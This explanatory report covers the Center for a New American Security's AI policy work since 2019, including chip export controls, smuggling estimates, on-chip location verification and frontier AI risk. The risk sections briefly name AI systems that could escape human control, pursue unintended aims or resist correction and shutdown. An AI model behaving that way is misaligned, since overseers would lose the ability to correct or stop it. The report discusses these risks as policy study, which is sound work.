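# The Center for a New American Security under Richard Fontaine, from 2019

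## What CNAS is and how AI became a main part of its work

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) is a think tank in Washington that works on defense and foreign policy. Kurt Campbell and Michèle Flournoy, who had both been Pentagon officials under Clinton, founded it in 2007, and Richard Fontaine has run it since February 2019. Under Fontaine, artificial intelligence grew from one of several research interests into a main part of CNAS's work, and on 10 November 2026 CNAS created a separate unit for it, the AI Policy Lab.

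### What the organization does

A think tank researches public policy and tries to get governments to adopt its proposals. It cannot make rules or spend public money, so much of its work is reaching the people who can. CNAS's job notice *Fellow / Senior Fellow, Technology and National Security Program* lists research, supervising junior staff, and meeting with senior officials, members of Congress and their aides as parts of the job.

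CNAS publishes long reports and a series of short commentaries. Its experts testify before congressional committees, and its Gaming Lab runs war games, in which players act out a crisis as rival governments and armed forces. CNAS also holds conferences and trains people early in their careers. In 2022, it chose 24 fellows, including military officers, civil servants and congressional staff, for a leadership program then in its 13th year (CNAS, 2022).

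The website menu above *Sovereign Agents*, a CNAS report on AI from late 2026, lists ten research areas: defense, the Indo-Pacific, Europe and Russia, the Middle East, military and civilian personnel, energy and economics, technology, national security law, a group of countries that CNAS calls "global swing states", and the AI Policy Lab. AI is a large part of CNAS's output, but CNAS still publishes on other subjects. Of the four reports featured on its homepage in late November 2026, one was about AI agents in the military and one was about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work. The other two were about munitions budgets and veterans.

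CNAS presents itself as bipartisan, a claim based mostly on its staff and board. Fontaine, the best example, advised the Republican senator John McCain on foreign policy from 2004 through the 2008 presidential campaign. When he became president of CNAS, the board's chairman was Richard Danzig, who had advised Barack Obama on foreign policy in that race, as Danzig recalled in CNAS's *Center for a New American Security Names New President* (2012). The board then included Madeleine Albright, secretary of state under Bill Clinton, and Richard Armitage, deputy secretary under George W. Bush. In government service the balance tilts toward Democrats, since both founders went on to senior posts under Democratic presidents.

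### The change of leadership in 2019

Victoria Nuland, a former diplomat, was chief executive for about a year before Fontaine. On 1 February 2019 CNAS (2019) announced that she was leaving immediately "to pursue other opportunities", and declined further comment. Fontaine became acting chief executive the same day while the board began a search. On 21 February CNAS (2019) announced that the board had chosen him.

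Fontaine had joined CNAS in 2009 as a senior fellow and had been its president, the post below chief executive, since 2012. Campbell, who by then chaired the board, cited his record in the executive branch, in Congress and at CNAS, and said the board, the research programs and the staff supported him. Flournoy and Armitage, both board members, also praised him. Nobody CNAS quoted in either announcement mentioned AI.

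### Military AI and the task force

The AI work was already under way by then. Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger and Pentagon planner who had spent several years at CNAS studying robotics and autonomy in war, was behind much of it. In July 2017 he became director of the Technology and National Security Program, which today covers AI, biotechnology and quantum technology. *Paul Scharre Named Director of CNAS Technology and National Security Program* (Urwitz, 2017) lists a small team of Scharre, one research associate and two new adjuncts, who are outside experts contributing alongside another job. Eight days later, CNAS launched a dedicated AI project, which *CNAS Launches Artificial Intelligence and Global Security Initiative* (Urwitz, 2017) describes as a study of how AI would change conflict and the sources of national power.

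The project's most visible part was a task force. In March 2018 CNAS (2018) named Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, and Andrew Moore, dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, as its chairs, with Scharre as executive director. The other 14 members came from universities, companies such as Cisco and the arms maker BAE Systems, and, in one case, OpenAI. The timing was related to a dispute over whether technology companies should work for the military at all. In *Pentagon Wants Silicon Valley’s Help on A.I*, Metz (2018) reported for the *New York Times* that the Pentagon needed Silicon Valley's help with AI, but that it was unclear whether the people who worked there would give it. Bringing former defense officials and AI researchers together was one way to work on that problem. Moore stressed that final decisions should stay with a human.

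The task force continued after Scharre stopped leading it. By August 2021 Martijn Rasser was directing the technology program, and CNAS also made him executive director of the task force (CNAS, 2021). Its ordinary membership had grown to 31, with newcomers including OpenAI's head of policy research and a policy lead from Google. The task force ended in 2023, according to CNAS's *Task Force on Artificial Intelligence and National Security (2018–2023)*.

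### *The American AI Century*

Ten months after Fontaine's appointment, CNAS moved from studying AI in war to proposing a national policy for AI as a whole. Its *The American AI Century* (2019) lists recommendations with short reasons, and Work warned in the foreword that readers who wanted a primer or a long argument should look elsewhere.

The most expensive recommendation was that the federal government spend $25 billion a year on AI research and development by fiscal year 2025. CNAS put unclassified defense spending on AI research at about $4 billion for 2020 and the White House's request for civilian AI research at nearly $1 billion, so the proposal meant roughly a fivefold increase. CNAS argued that public money had paid for the basic research behind the transistor, the Internet and satellite navigation, which American companies later built on, and that a government that kept relying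 on private enterprise alone would be depending on those old investments. Federal research spending had fallen from about 1.2 percent of national income in 1976 to about 0.7 percent in 2018, and the American share of the world's research spending had fallen from 69 percent in 1960 to 28 percent in 2016. China had quadrupled its research spending as a share of its economy since 1996.

These figures don't fully support the conclusion, because most of them cover research of every kind, and AI is only a part of it. CNAS conceded that nobody outside China had complete annual figures for the Chinese government's spending on AI. Corporate spending heavily favored the United States. Five large American technology firms spent $80.5 billion on research in 2018, against $9.1 billion for Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent together, so a supporter of the hands-off approach could cite the same pages. CNAS would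 answer that today's corporate strength grew out of public research done decades ago, and so is a poor guide to who will lead in twenty years. That seems right, but it is a better argument for more public research in general than for any particular sum. In its summary, CNAS defended the $25 billion chiefly as affordable, at less than 19 percent of all federal research spending.

CNAS proposed changes to immigration as well as spending. It wanted Congress to raise the cap on H-1B visas, which let companies hire skilled foreigners temporarily, and to remove it for people with advanced degrees. It also proposed a new visa, requiring no employer sponsor, for people who committed to working in the American market for ten years. But it wanted consular officials to screen out applicants who showed signs of espionage risk, and not to limit their scrutiny to those sponsored by the Chinese military.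 These aims conflict, since wider screening will also keep out some of the talent that the visa reforms are supposed to attract. CNAS held that the country needed both and said that measures against theft had to respect American freedoms.

The hardware chapter matters most for what came later. Compute means the chips, data centers and other infrastructure used to train and run AI models. In 2019 CNAS treated it largely as a problem of domestic access, because startups and university researchers could not afford enough of it. The recommendations also include export controls, which are government rules that ban the sale of certain goods or technology abroad or require a license for it. These controls apply to chipmaking machines, and allies such as Japan and the Netherlands would take part because their firms also make them. The recommendations include no separate control on finished AI chips.

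*Washington Must Bet Big on AI or Lose Its Global Clout* (Knight, 2019), an article in *Wired*, described the blueprint as the latest of several reports on what AI meant for America's future. Six weeks earlier, a commission Congress had set up on AI and national security had published its interim report, whose headings included research money, talent, protecting American technology and cooperation with allies. CNAS was adding detail to a program that much of Washington already favored in outline.

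### The turn to compute

Compute became a separate subject in August 2022, when CNAS (2022) started a multiyear project on AI safety and stability with money from the foundation Open Philanthropy. Its three strands covered how to prevent catastrophic failures of AI systems, how the Defense Department checks that its AI is safe, and "compute governance", the use of control over computing hardware to shape how AI develops. Five CNAS programs took part, so the technology staff were no longer the only ones working on AI.

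The subject of the work was also changing. The early work had been about weapons and armed forces, but by mid-2023 CNAS experts were advising the White House on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. CNAS (2023) summarized that advice and listed measures for the whole life of such a model, from safety research to tests around its release.

This work requires people who understand chips and data centers, and CNAS hired some. Tim Fist had been a machine learning engineer and then head of strategy and governance at Fathom Radiant, an AI hardware developer. After about a year as a full-time fellow, he moved to an adjunct post in March 2024, still working on the security of the AI chip supply chain (CNAS, 2024). He now works mainly at the Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, where he directs emerging technology policy, according to ITIF's profile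 *Tim Fist*.

Vivek Chilukuri has directed the program since October 2023. He had helped write technology legislation while working for Senator Michael Bennet, a Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, and before that had advised an under secretary at the State Department. Fontaine praised his experience in both places when CNAS announced the appointment (CNAS, 2023). Janet Egan, who later became his deputy, had worked on 5G security, supply chains and critical technologies in the Australian prime minister's department. At CNAS she specialized in compute policy. She was still deputy director and a senior fellow in November 2025, when she and two co-authors published *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a report on managing AI risks (Egan, Michaels and Withers, 2025).

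CNAS expanded its AI work and staff during 2025. In March the Defense Program opened an initiative on AI and autonomous systems in future wars, which CNAS (2025) announced separately from the technology program's projects. In December CNAS (2025) announced three hires for what it now called the AI Security and Stability Initiative. Daniel Remler, the most senior of the three, had led AI policy in the State Department's office for emerging technology. James Sanders had studied trends in AI capabilities and infrastructure at the research group Epoch AI, and Liam Epstein had run educational programs on AI safety and biosecurity. Scharre, by then executive vice president, and Chilukuri welcomed them. In February 2026 CNAS (2026) brought back Nathaniel Fick as a distinguished senior fellow in the technology program. Fick had been chief executive of CNAS from 2009 to 2012 and, more recently, the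 first American ambassador for cyberspace and digital policy.

### The AI Policy Lab

CNAS launched the AI Policy Lab on 10 November 2026. In the press release, carried by Targeted News Service, CNAS called the Lab "a major expansion of its decade-plus leadership" on AI and national security, and promised deeper research and new recruits. Its first dedicated AI initiative dates from July 2017, so "decade-plus" is accurate only if it includes Scharre's earlier work on robotics and autonomy.

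On paper, the Lab has taken AI out of the technology program. In September 2025, CNAS's website menu still listed "America's AI Leadership" under Technology and National Security. By December 2026 that heading was gone, leaving biotechnology, quantum technology and China's digital infrastructure abroad, and the Lab was a research area of equal rank with the program. The old heading is the best guide to the agenda the Lab probably inherits. Under it, CNAS's *America's AI Leadership* described the technology program's three tasks: finding the bottlenecks in energy and computing that could slow American AI, designing rules that weigh innovation against risk, and spreading American AI abroad to counter China. Military AI has stayed with the Defense Program.

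The staff has changed less than the menu. On 1 December 2026, CNAS's *Technology & National Security* still included AI in the program's remit. It also still listed Remler as a senior fellow and Caleb Withers and Ben Hayum as AI policy researchers. Egan had become an adjunct senior fellow and Sanders an adjunct associate fellow, and Epstein was no longer listed.

Turnover of this sort is common at CNAS. In early 2025 eight of its experts signed a submission on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which is listed on CNAS's *Janet Egan* page. Only four of the eight were still resident experts in December 2026: Chilukuri, Scharre, Withers and the defense fellow Josh Wallin. About six of the 31 resident experts listed then worked wholly or largely on AI policy outside the Defense Program: Scharre, Chilukuri, Remler, Withers, Hayum and Maria Dooling, an associate fellow for AI security and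 stability. In 2017 the whole technology program had two staff members and two new adjuncts. It now relies far more on adjuncts, who are 22 of the 33 people on its team page.

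## Competition with China and the case for controlling AI chips

CNAS's work on AI chips rests on a view of China that Fontaine set out with Robert Blackwill, a former ambassador to India, in their book *Lost Decade* (2024). In 2011 the Obama administration announced a "pivot to Asia" that was meant to shift military, economic and diplomatic effort toward the region. Blackwill and Fontaine argue that the shift mostly never happened. Crises in the Middle East and Europe held Washington's attention, the United States abandoned the Pacific trade agreement it had negotiated, and successive governments underestimated how fast China was gaining. They count this among the worst failures of American foreign policy since 1945, and they want Washington to move forces from the Middle East and Europe to Asia. The book is partly a criticism of work by one of CNAS's own founders, since Kurt Campbell, who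 co-founded the center, was one of the pivot's architects.

The book is about grand strategy, but its lesson that Washington should use an advantage over China while it still has one also applies to chips.

### The controls since 2022

On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration barred sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and of much of the equipment for making them. The rules used fixed performance thresholds and, as an article in Foreign Policy (2023) explained, also covered chips made abroad with American technology, software or equipment. Nvidia, which designs most of the world's AI chips, then sold China slightly weaker versions of its chips, the A800 and H800. An update to the rules on 17 October 2023 barred those sales. In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which capped chip exports to most of the world. The Trump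 administration said in May that it would not enforce the rule.

Trump has alternated between restricting and allowing chip sales to China. In April 2025 his administration required a license for the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to fit the earlier limits. Nvidia wrote down $5.5 billion of inventory (Dyos, 2025, *Jensen Huang blasts U.S. curbs on the sale of Nvidia chips*). That summer the administration let H20 sales resume, and in December 2025 Trump approved sales of the stronger H200, according to The Wire China. Meanwhile, Congress was considering limits on the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) described this combination as mixed signals about what Washington wanted. On 16 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency,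 restricted rented compute and formally repealed the Diffusion Rule. By early December Congress was considering further limits on chip sales.

CNAS takes no positions as an institution, and no single author there makes the whole argument for these controls. Put together, their case has four premises:

1. Compute largely decides who leads in AI.
2. The United States and its allies control the supply of the best chips.
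3. Withholding those chips slows China more than it hurts America.
4. Washington can enforce the rules.

The case needs all four. If the last one fails, for example, American firms lose sales while China gets the chips anyway.

### Compute and the lead in AI

In CNAS's *Global Compute and National Security* (2025), Egan argued that the country with the most compute can train the strongest models, serve the most users and run the experiments that lead to better methods. She expected these advantages to reinforce each other. Compute is also easier to control than ideas, because chips are physical objects with a narrow supply chain, while know-how can spread through conversation or distillation (training one model on another's outputs).

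The main evidence against this premise is how closely Chinese models follow American ones. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 a little more than four months after OpenAI released o1, with about the same performance. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) attributes recent Chinese advances to better memory management and synthetic data rather than to the most advanced chips.

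In a 2025 CNAS working paper, *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, Grunewald and Fist answered that DeepSeek had used H800s, which Chinese firms could buy legally until October 2023. These were only 10 to 30 percent less powerful than the chips on sale elsewhere, so the controls had barely begun to matter. They also quoted DeepSeek's founder, who had said in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

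That answer was good in June 2025 but is weaker now. Egan expected the gap between the two countries to widen as the controls took hold. In December 2026, Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* put the best Chinese open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run) only about three months behind the best publicly available closed models.

This is odd given Egan's own figures. She noted that the compute needed to train a model of given ability halves about every eight months. At that rate, a laboratory with a quarter of its rival's compute would match the rival's current model in 16 months without any new chips. One would expect a three-month lag from a laboratory with about three-quarters of its rival's compute. So either Chinese laboratories have much more compute than the controls should allow, through smuggling, renting and licensed sales,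 or they are compensating with better methods and distillation. Only better methods and distillation would count against the first premise, because extra compute is a problem of enforcement. Both explanations are probably true to some extent, and the public data isn't good enough to separate them.

Chatham House also objects that a country's success depends on how quickly AI spreads through its economy, as well as on whether it has the best model. This partly supports CNAS's case, since serving a model to hundreds of millions of people also takes chips. But the small, specialized models that Chatham House expects to spread need fewer chips.

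### Who controls the supply

The evidence for the second premise is stronger. Grunewald and Fist put Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at 80 to 95 percent. Only two of the 22 notable models developed entirely in China by 2025 were trained on Chinese chips. The best chip that Washington barred was two to three times as powerful for training as the best Chinese one.

Huawei is the main challenger. In an analysis that The Wire China reviewed, Nvidia warned that Huawei's production and sales would "soar" if Nvidia stayed out of the Chinese market. The analysis gave no timeframe and left out the difference in performance between the two companies' chips. Nvidia also had billions of dollars in sales at stake.

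Some of Huawei's early supply came from the allies whose cooperation the premise assumes. According to reports that Grunewald and Fist used, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made two to three million dies, the pieces of silicon inside a chip, for Huawei's Ascend line. Each Ascend 910C takes two dies, and about a quarter of the chips fail in packaging, so those dies are enough for roughly 750,000 to 1.1 million finished chips. This supply is evidence of a leak in the allied supply chain more than of Chinese self-sufficiency.

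China's largest AI data centers still have far less computing power than America's. In November 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* that one of China's largest had about 7 percent of the capacity of the largest American one. But Egan pointed to a Chinese state chip fund of close to $100 billion and warned that China could eventually build a supply chain that Washington cannot restrict.

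### Who loses more

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has called the controls a failure, and the H20 write-down shows that they cost American companies money. Chatham House says restrictions also give Chinese firms a reason to innovate, citing Huawei's Mate 60 Pro, a 5G phone that appeared in 2023 despite controls meant to hold Huawei back.

CNAS answered this line of criticism in *Scrapping AI Export Controls Is Self-Defeating* (2025), a response in The Wall Street Journal to an op-ed by Aaron Ginn. Ginn had argued that every Nvidia chip sold abroad is a gain for American software and values. CNAS replied that this is true only if Chinese customers stay dependent on Nvidia, and that Beijing has spent decades replacing foreign suppliers with domestic ones. Xi Jinping was backing substitutes for Nvidia long before Washington imposed any restrictions. On this view, selling chips earns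 Nvidia a few years of revenue and helps Chinese laboratories until China drops Nvidia anyway.

This is a strong reply, and later events fit it. By 2026, according to Lawfare, China had approved imports of the chips that Washington was now willing to sell, but had also limited them. This is also awkward for CNAS, because a government desperate for American chips would be unlikely to limit them. The reply also claimed that the H20 restrictions "appear to have been working" until Huang's lobbying reversed them, but they had been in force for about three months, which is too short to show much.

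The reply described the controls as a "strategic speed bump", never intended as a brick wall. Wessner (2026) similarly holds, in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, that controls can delay China but cannot secure a lasting American lead. He wants targeted restrictions together with sustained investment at home. CNAS had also called for large public investment in its 2019 blueprint. The two sides differ mainly on how much a delay is worth. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, concedes at the outset that export controls work only if they reach very far, which hurts American firms and encourages other countries to build supply chains without them.

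### Smuggling and rented compute

The fourth premise has the most evidence against it, and much of that evidence comes from CNAS. Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand controlled AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000. In an October 2023 paper, they had put the chance of more than 12,500 smuggled chips at 50 percent.

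Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so the estimate combines two smuggling routes, weighted by probability. Each route is split into factors, such as the number of sellers and the number of chips each one sells in a year, and each factor has a range based on public reporting. The result is a range of possible totals, mostly extrapolated from a few known cases.

Six news outlets had reported large-scale smuggling. In one case, a company in eastern China ordered about 2,400 H100 chips for $120 million. A broker in Malaysia helped it set up a shell company with a website and an email address, and rented space in a local data center so that the chips would be there if Nvidia's inspectors came. The chips went to China some weeks later.

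Grunewald and Fist also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 57 listings for servers with controlled chips and 75 for single cards. Sellers who gave their stock reported an average of about 1,200 chips for servers and 400 for single cards. At those averages, the listings would total nearly 100,000 chips. But only some sellers on one site gave a figure, and some of the listings were probably fake. The biggest deals, though, would never appear on a public website.

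The paper acknowledges most of this, but not consistently. In one place it says the evidence "strongly suggests" at least 100,000 smuggled chips, which is too confident for an estimate whose range starts at 10,000. Smuggled chips might have supplied between 1 and 40 percent of the training compute China acquired in 2024, with a median of 10 percent. For running models, the median was 6 percent. At the median, smuggling was a serious problem, but most of China's new compute came from Huawei and from chips that Nvidia sold legally.

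Their explanation for the leak is that enforcement is weak. BIS had $55 million for export enforcement in 2024, less than smugglers probably earned from three reported deals, and one officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. They recommended that:

- chip companies check their buyers and distributors more thoroughly;
- BIS require notice whenever controlled chips are exported or change owner;
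- chip designers add a way to verify a chip's location;
- intelligence agencies share what they know about smuggling with BIS;
- Congress reward whistleblowers and let private people sue violators;
- Congress raise the BIS budget from $191 million to $313 million.

Others have since reached similar conclusions. CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* found that evasion is probably more common than suspected, and proposed certified distributors and approved shipping firms. In 2026, after revelations that smugglers had diverted Super Micro servers to China, two senators from different parties asked the Commerce Department to halt Nvidia exports to China and Southeast Asia, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Senators call for a halt to Nvidia GPU exports*. Feith (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee in June that recent news was a sign that "vast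 quantities" of the most advanced American AI technology had reached China.

Renting chips is a simpler way around the controls, and for years it was legal. BIS decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that selling computing power over a network was not an export. A Chinese company could therefore use chips in Malaysia that it could not bring into China. CNAS and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) had addressed this gap in a series that, according to CSET, outlined a way to cut off cloud access and the pros and cons of doing so.

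The November 2026 rule narrows the gap. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, exporters now need a license if they know the chips will go to a data center providing large amounts of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100 chips. Requiring a license only when exporters know this could be a weak point. Grunewald and Fist had already complained that American rules reward exporters for not finding out who ends up with their chips.

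### How a chip could prove where it is

Location verification is a check, made with a chip's own help, that the chip is in the country it was licensed for. It is one kind of hardware-enabled mechanism, a function built into a chip or its firmware that helps to verify or limit where and how the chip is used. The best-known method relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light:

1. A trusted server in a known place sends the chip a new random number.
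2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends the result back.
3. The server checks the signature, which identifies the chip, and measures how long the exchange took.
4. Half of that time, multiplied by the speed of light, is the greatest distance at which the chip can be.

Suppose a server in Singapore contacts a chip and gets a reply 10 milliseconds later. The signal spent at most 5 milliseconds traveling each way. Light covers about 300 kilometers per millisecond in empty space, so the chip is at most 1,500 kilometers away. In optical fiber, where light is slower, the limit is about 1,000 kilometers. The Chinese island of Hainan is almost 2,000 kilometers from Singapore, and the Chinese mainland is farther, so the chip is in neither place.

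A fast reply is good evidence of a chip's location because a smuggler can delay a reply but cannot speed one up. A slow reply is much weaker evidence, since a congested network or an indirect cable could also cause it, so it only gives inspectors a reason to visit.

Grunewald and Fist proposed that BIS make such proofs a condition of importing chips. The owner would show periodically that the chips were not in China. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) adds that honest owners could use the proof to cut their compliance work, an argument that should appeal to industry.

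*Secure, Governable Chips* had gone further. Aarne, Fist and Withers wanted each chip to have a secure module that would check for approved, up-to-date firmware and, where the rules required one, a valid license to operate. If the check failed, the module could stop the chip from working. To achieve this, they recommended that the White House set up a group of agencies led by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and that the Commerce Department use advance market commitments, which are promises to buy a product once someone has developed it. They expected development to take 18 months to four years and wide deployment another four years, so the mechanism could do little about the chips already in China.

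One of the three main objections concerns security. Somebody who extracts the secret key from a chip can answer a location check from Singapore while the chip is in Shenzhen. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) warns that firmware-based mechanisms could be open to physical attacks on a single weak point. It proposes spreading thousands of small security blocks across each chip so that an attacker would have to defeat many of them, but this design requires new chips.

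Privacy is less of a problem for location checks than for licenses. The timing of a reply reveals roughly how far away the chip is, but not what it is computing. A licensing module that can switch the chip off gives much more power to whoever controls it. Aarne and colleagues made protecting users' privacy one of their design aims.

The objection about sales is harder to answer. Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, argued in August 2025 that building kill switches into chips would be a gift to hackers and would damage trust in American technology. Foreign buyers may well suspect that a location check is the first step toward a kill switch. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* predicts that the industry will also resist location verification because of its cost and complexity if Congress passes the Chip Security Act, which would require it. CNAS answers that sales would suffer more without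 location checks, because if Washington cannot tell honest buyers from smugglers, it will be tempted to ban exports to whole countries.

### Selling compute to everyone else

Egan's *Global Compute and National Security* tries to combine denying compute to China with promoting American compute elsewhere. She set three goals: to keep training of the most advanced models in the United States and its closest allies, to keep China away from compute that would give it military or strategic advantages, and to make the United States the AI partner other countries prefer. Partners would get plenty of compute, but not enough for frontier AI.

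She reasoned that restriction alone drives customers away. The Diffusion Rule had shown other governments that Washington was willing to cap their supply of chips, and even close allies were calling for alternatives. She recommended stricter enforcement against smuggling, public investment in American AI projects abroad, and technical privacy protections for countries worried about depending on American data centers. She also wanted to give partners access to useful AI applications, so that fewer would feel they needed their own frontier compute.

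Egan named six priority countries. Australia and Britain, as trusted partners at the frontier, would help the United States overcome shortages in areas such as energy. Brazil and India would each get a tailored agreement. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia already had agreements with the Trump administration, and the Emirati agreement included a plan for 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year.

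That last number is more than three times the median estimate of what smugglers moved to China in all of 2024, and a supply of that size is hard to call "below the frontier". Egan wanted safeguards to keep the Gulf states from overtaking the United States, but the details were still being negotiated when she wrote. Each new foreign data center is also another place where chips could disappear or Chinese companies could rent them, so promotion depends on enforcement at least as much as denial does.

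### The Nvidia scandal

Megaspeed, a data center company in Singapore, became the test case. According to AFP's *AI and spies* (2026), the *New York Times* reported on 29 October 2026 that American intelligence officials believed Alice Huang, an executive linked to the company, had been passing information to Beijing. The newspaper also reported suspicions that Megaspeed had steered Nvidia chips to China. By AFP's account, Nvidia's Jensen Huang admitted an affair with Alice Huang, denied giving away secrets and resigned on 12 November. China called the spying allegations baseless. Nvidia's board reinstated him on 23 November, with "input" from senior American officials.

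Emily Kilcrease and Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS treated the affair as a matter for lawmakers in their commentary "The Nvidia Scandal Is a Wake-Up Call for Congress". Their colleague Michelle Nie Duncan wrote an explanation of the remote access rule, which BIS issued four days after Huang resigned. Reporters kept finding more cases. Yang (2026), in *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show*, wrote about buyers already under American restrictions, and CBS News (2026), in *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips*, identified two Chinese-owned customers in the United States.

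It makes sense to criticize Washington, but the CNAS remedies only partly fit the Megaspeed case. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blamed the Commerce Department for leaving Megaspeed off a trade blacklist, although other departments had supported adding it "for months". If he is right, the government already suspected Megaspeed and did not act, and a larger budget for BIS would not have solved that. Location verification might not have helped either, because the chips may have been where they were supposed to be. Nvidia had told Tom's Hardware in December 2025 that it had visited Megaspeed's sites repeatedly and found the chips there, running a cloud service that the rules allowed.

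Huang answered questions from two House committees on 1 December and was due before the Senate Banking Committee two days later. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) suggested that Trump, who had approved the H200 sales a year earlier, might have to bargain.

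## Frontier AI as a national security risk

U.S. chip controls are meant to deny China the advantages of AI. CNAS authors also consider AI dangerous in itself, whoever builds it. Until about 2023 they wrote mostly about the risks of using it in weapons and military command. Since then they have written more about general-purpose models, which could help people make biological weapons or could themselves escape human control.

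### War at machine speed

Scharre came to the subject as a soldier. He told TIME that when his unit found a roadside bomb in Iraq in 2007, a small robot came to defuse it instead of the technician in a heavy protective suit he had expected. He later led the working group that drafted the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons.

Paul Scharre worries most about the speed of automated combat. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he compared future combat to stock trading, where algorithms act within milliseconds and have caused sudden crashes. Two automated militaries could stumble into a "flash war" that escalates before anyone can stop it, even if neither side wants one. If one side's machines make faster decisions, even bad ones, the other side feels pressure to automate too. CNAS's *Paul Scharre on How AI Could Transform the Nature of War* (2025) calls the end point a "battlefield singularity",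 at which machines have replaced people in much of the military because people can't keep up.

CNAS authors looked for remedies in arms control. *Sharper* (2022), CNAS's overview of its AI work, describes a study by Scharre and Megan Lamberth of past attempts to limit weapons, including failed ones. The two argued that governments can still shape AI early in ways that make later control easier, in response to skeptics who consider it too hard to control because civilians develop it for general use. Robert Work proposed seven principles for using autonomous weapons, meant to preserve human judgment and responsibility over the use of force and to reduce the risk of weapons attacking unintended targets.

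Noah Greene argued in 2023 that the five recognized nuclear powers should agree to keep a person firmly in control of nuclear command. He cited Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of American missiles to be a false alarm; software built to act on such a warning might have treated it as real.

In May 2018, before Fontaine became chief executive, CNAS (2018) published a report that focused more on accidents than attacks. It argued that if one country accidentally releases a pathogen or a dangerous AI system, the damage may spread to others. The report therefore called for common reporting systems, contingency plans and treaties, even between rivals.

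### From weapons to general-purpose models

The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 changed what CNAS wrote about. *Sharper*, which CNAS published in July 2023, still covered military AI but gave much of its space to frontier models. Tim Fist, Markus Anderljung and others had proposed that governments regulate such models, because developers would otherwise shift too much of the risk onto society. Scharre asked whether AI would concentrate power in a few hands, as nuclear weapons did, or spread widely, as smartphones did.

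As of late 2026, only a few companies can afford to train the most capable models, but Chinese models that anyone can download follow within months. Rules for a handful of American companies can therefore delay the spread of a dangerous ability, but probably not for long.

CNAS also renamed its main project on these risks. The project was called "Artificial Intelligence Safety and Stability" in 2022, and CNAS still used that name on its website after the AI deals with Gulf states in May 2025. By December 2025, it was called the "Security and Stability" initiative.

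CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence Security and Stability* lists five strands for the project, up from three in 2022. The new ones cover Chinese decision-making and the use of economic policy to shape AI's spread. The risks it names include cyberattacks, biological weapons, damage to the financial system, misalignment (an AI system pursuing aims its makers did not intend) and loss of control (people no longer being able to correct or shut down an AI system). The project's title no longer includes the word "safety", but its work now covers more of what AI researchers usually mean by the term.

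### Preparation as a way to stay ahead

The fullest CNAS case for managing these risks is *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, which Egan, Spencer Michaels and Withers published in November 2025. They argue that the government helps America lead in AI by preparing for its risks. The title seems to be a response to Vice President JD Vance, who warned in Paris that February that too much regulation "would mean paralyzing one of the most promising technologies" in generations.

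Egan and colleagues conclude that a government that waits for full evidence will act too late, because AI is progressing quickly and safeguards take time to build. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, announced in November 2023, did better than 43 percent of experts on a test of practical problems in virology laboratories, some of which also matter for weapons. By 2025, OpenAI's o3 did better than 94 percent. Most virologists in a survey had expected no model to beat a top team until after 2030.

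They then argue that companies won't manage the risks well on their own. The leading American laboratories have published safety frameworks, but these are voluntary, and keeping to them costs more as models become more dangerous. Google agreed in 2024 to report publicly on what its systems could do, but when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro a year later, it took three weeks to publish a short description and more than a month to publish a fuller safety evaluation. Companies also lack secret knowledge that the government has. Since early 2024 Anthropic has worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after American nuclear weapons, to find out whether its models reveal dangerous information about such weapons.

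Public trust links safety to leadership. After the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986, the United States approved no new reactors for more than 30 years. Egan and colleagues fear that one large AI accident could stall AI in the same way. Their hopeful example is aviation, where early airline leaders asked for federal regulation because official standards would persuade people that flying was safe. Egan and colleagues admit that the comparison is imperfect, since a plane crash is easy to see and AI can fail in many less obvious ways.

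The nuclear example supports only part of their case. At Three Mile Island, the containment system worked and nobody died, but the public still turned against nuclear power. Egan and colleagues would answer that agencies also need to rehearse their response so that a setback doesn't cause panic. That is plausible, but the history of nuclear power provides no evidence for it.

Their nine recommendations would build three abilities:

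- To see risks coming, the government would make the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, the lead agency on AI risks and fund it properly. Congress would protect whistleblowers at AI companies. Officials would also prepare a plan for mandatory testing and information sharing in case voluntary cooperation fails.
- To change policy quickly, the White House would set up a working group on AI and national security that reports regularly to Congress. Agencies would write plans for particular emergencies in advance and coordinate their policies with allies.
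- To respond to incidents, agencies and companies would practice together, share information about threats and review what went wrong afterward. They would also discuss good practice with other countries, including adversaries.

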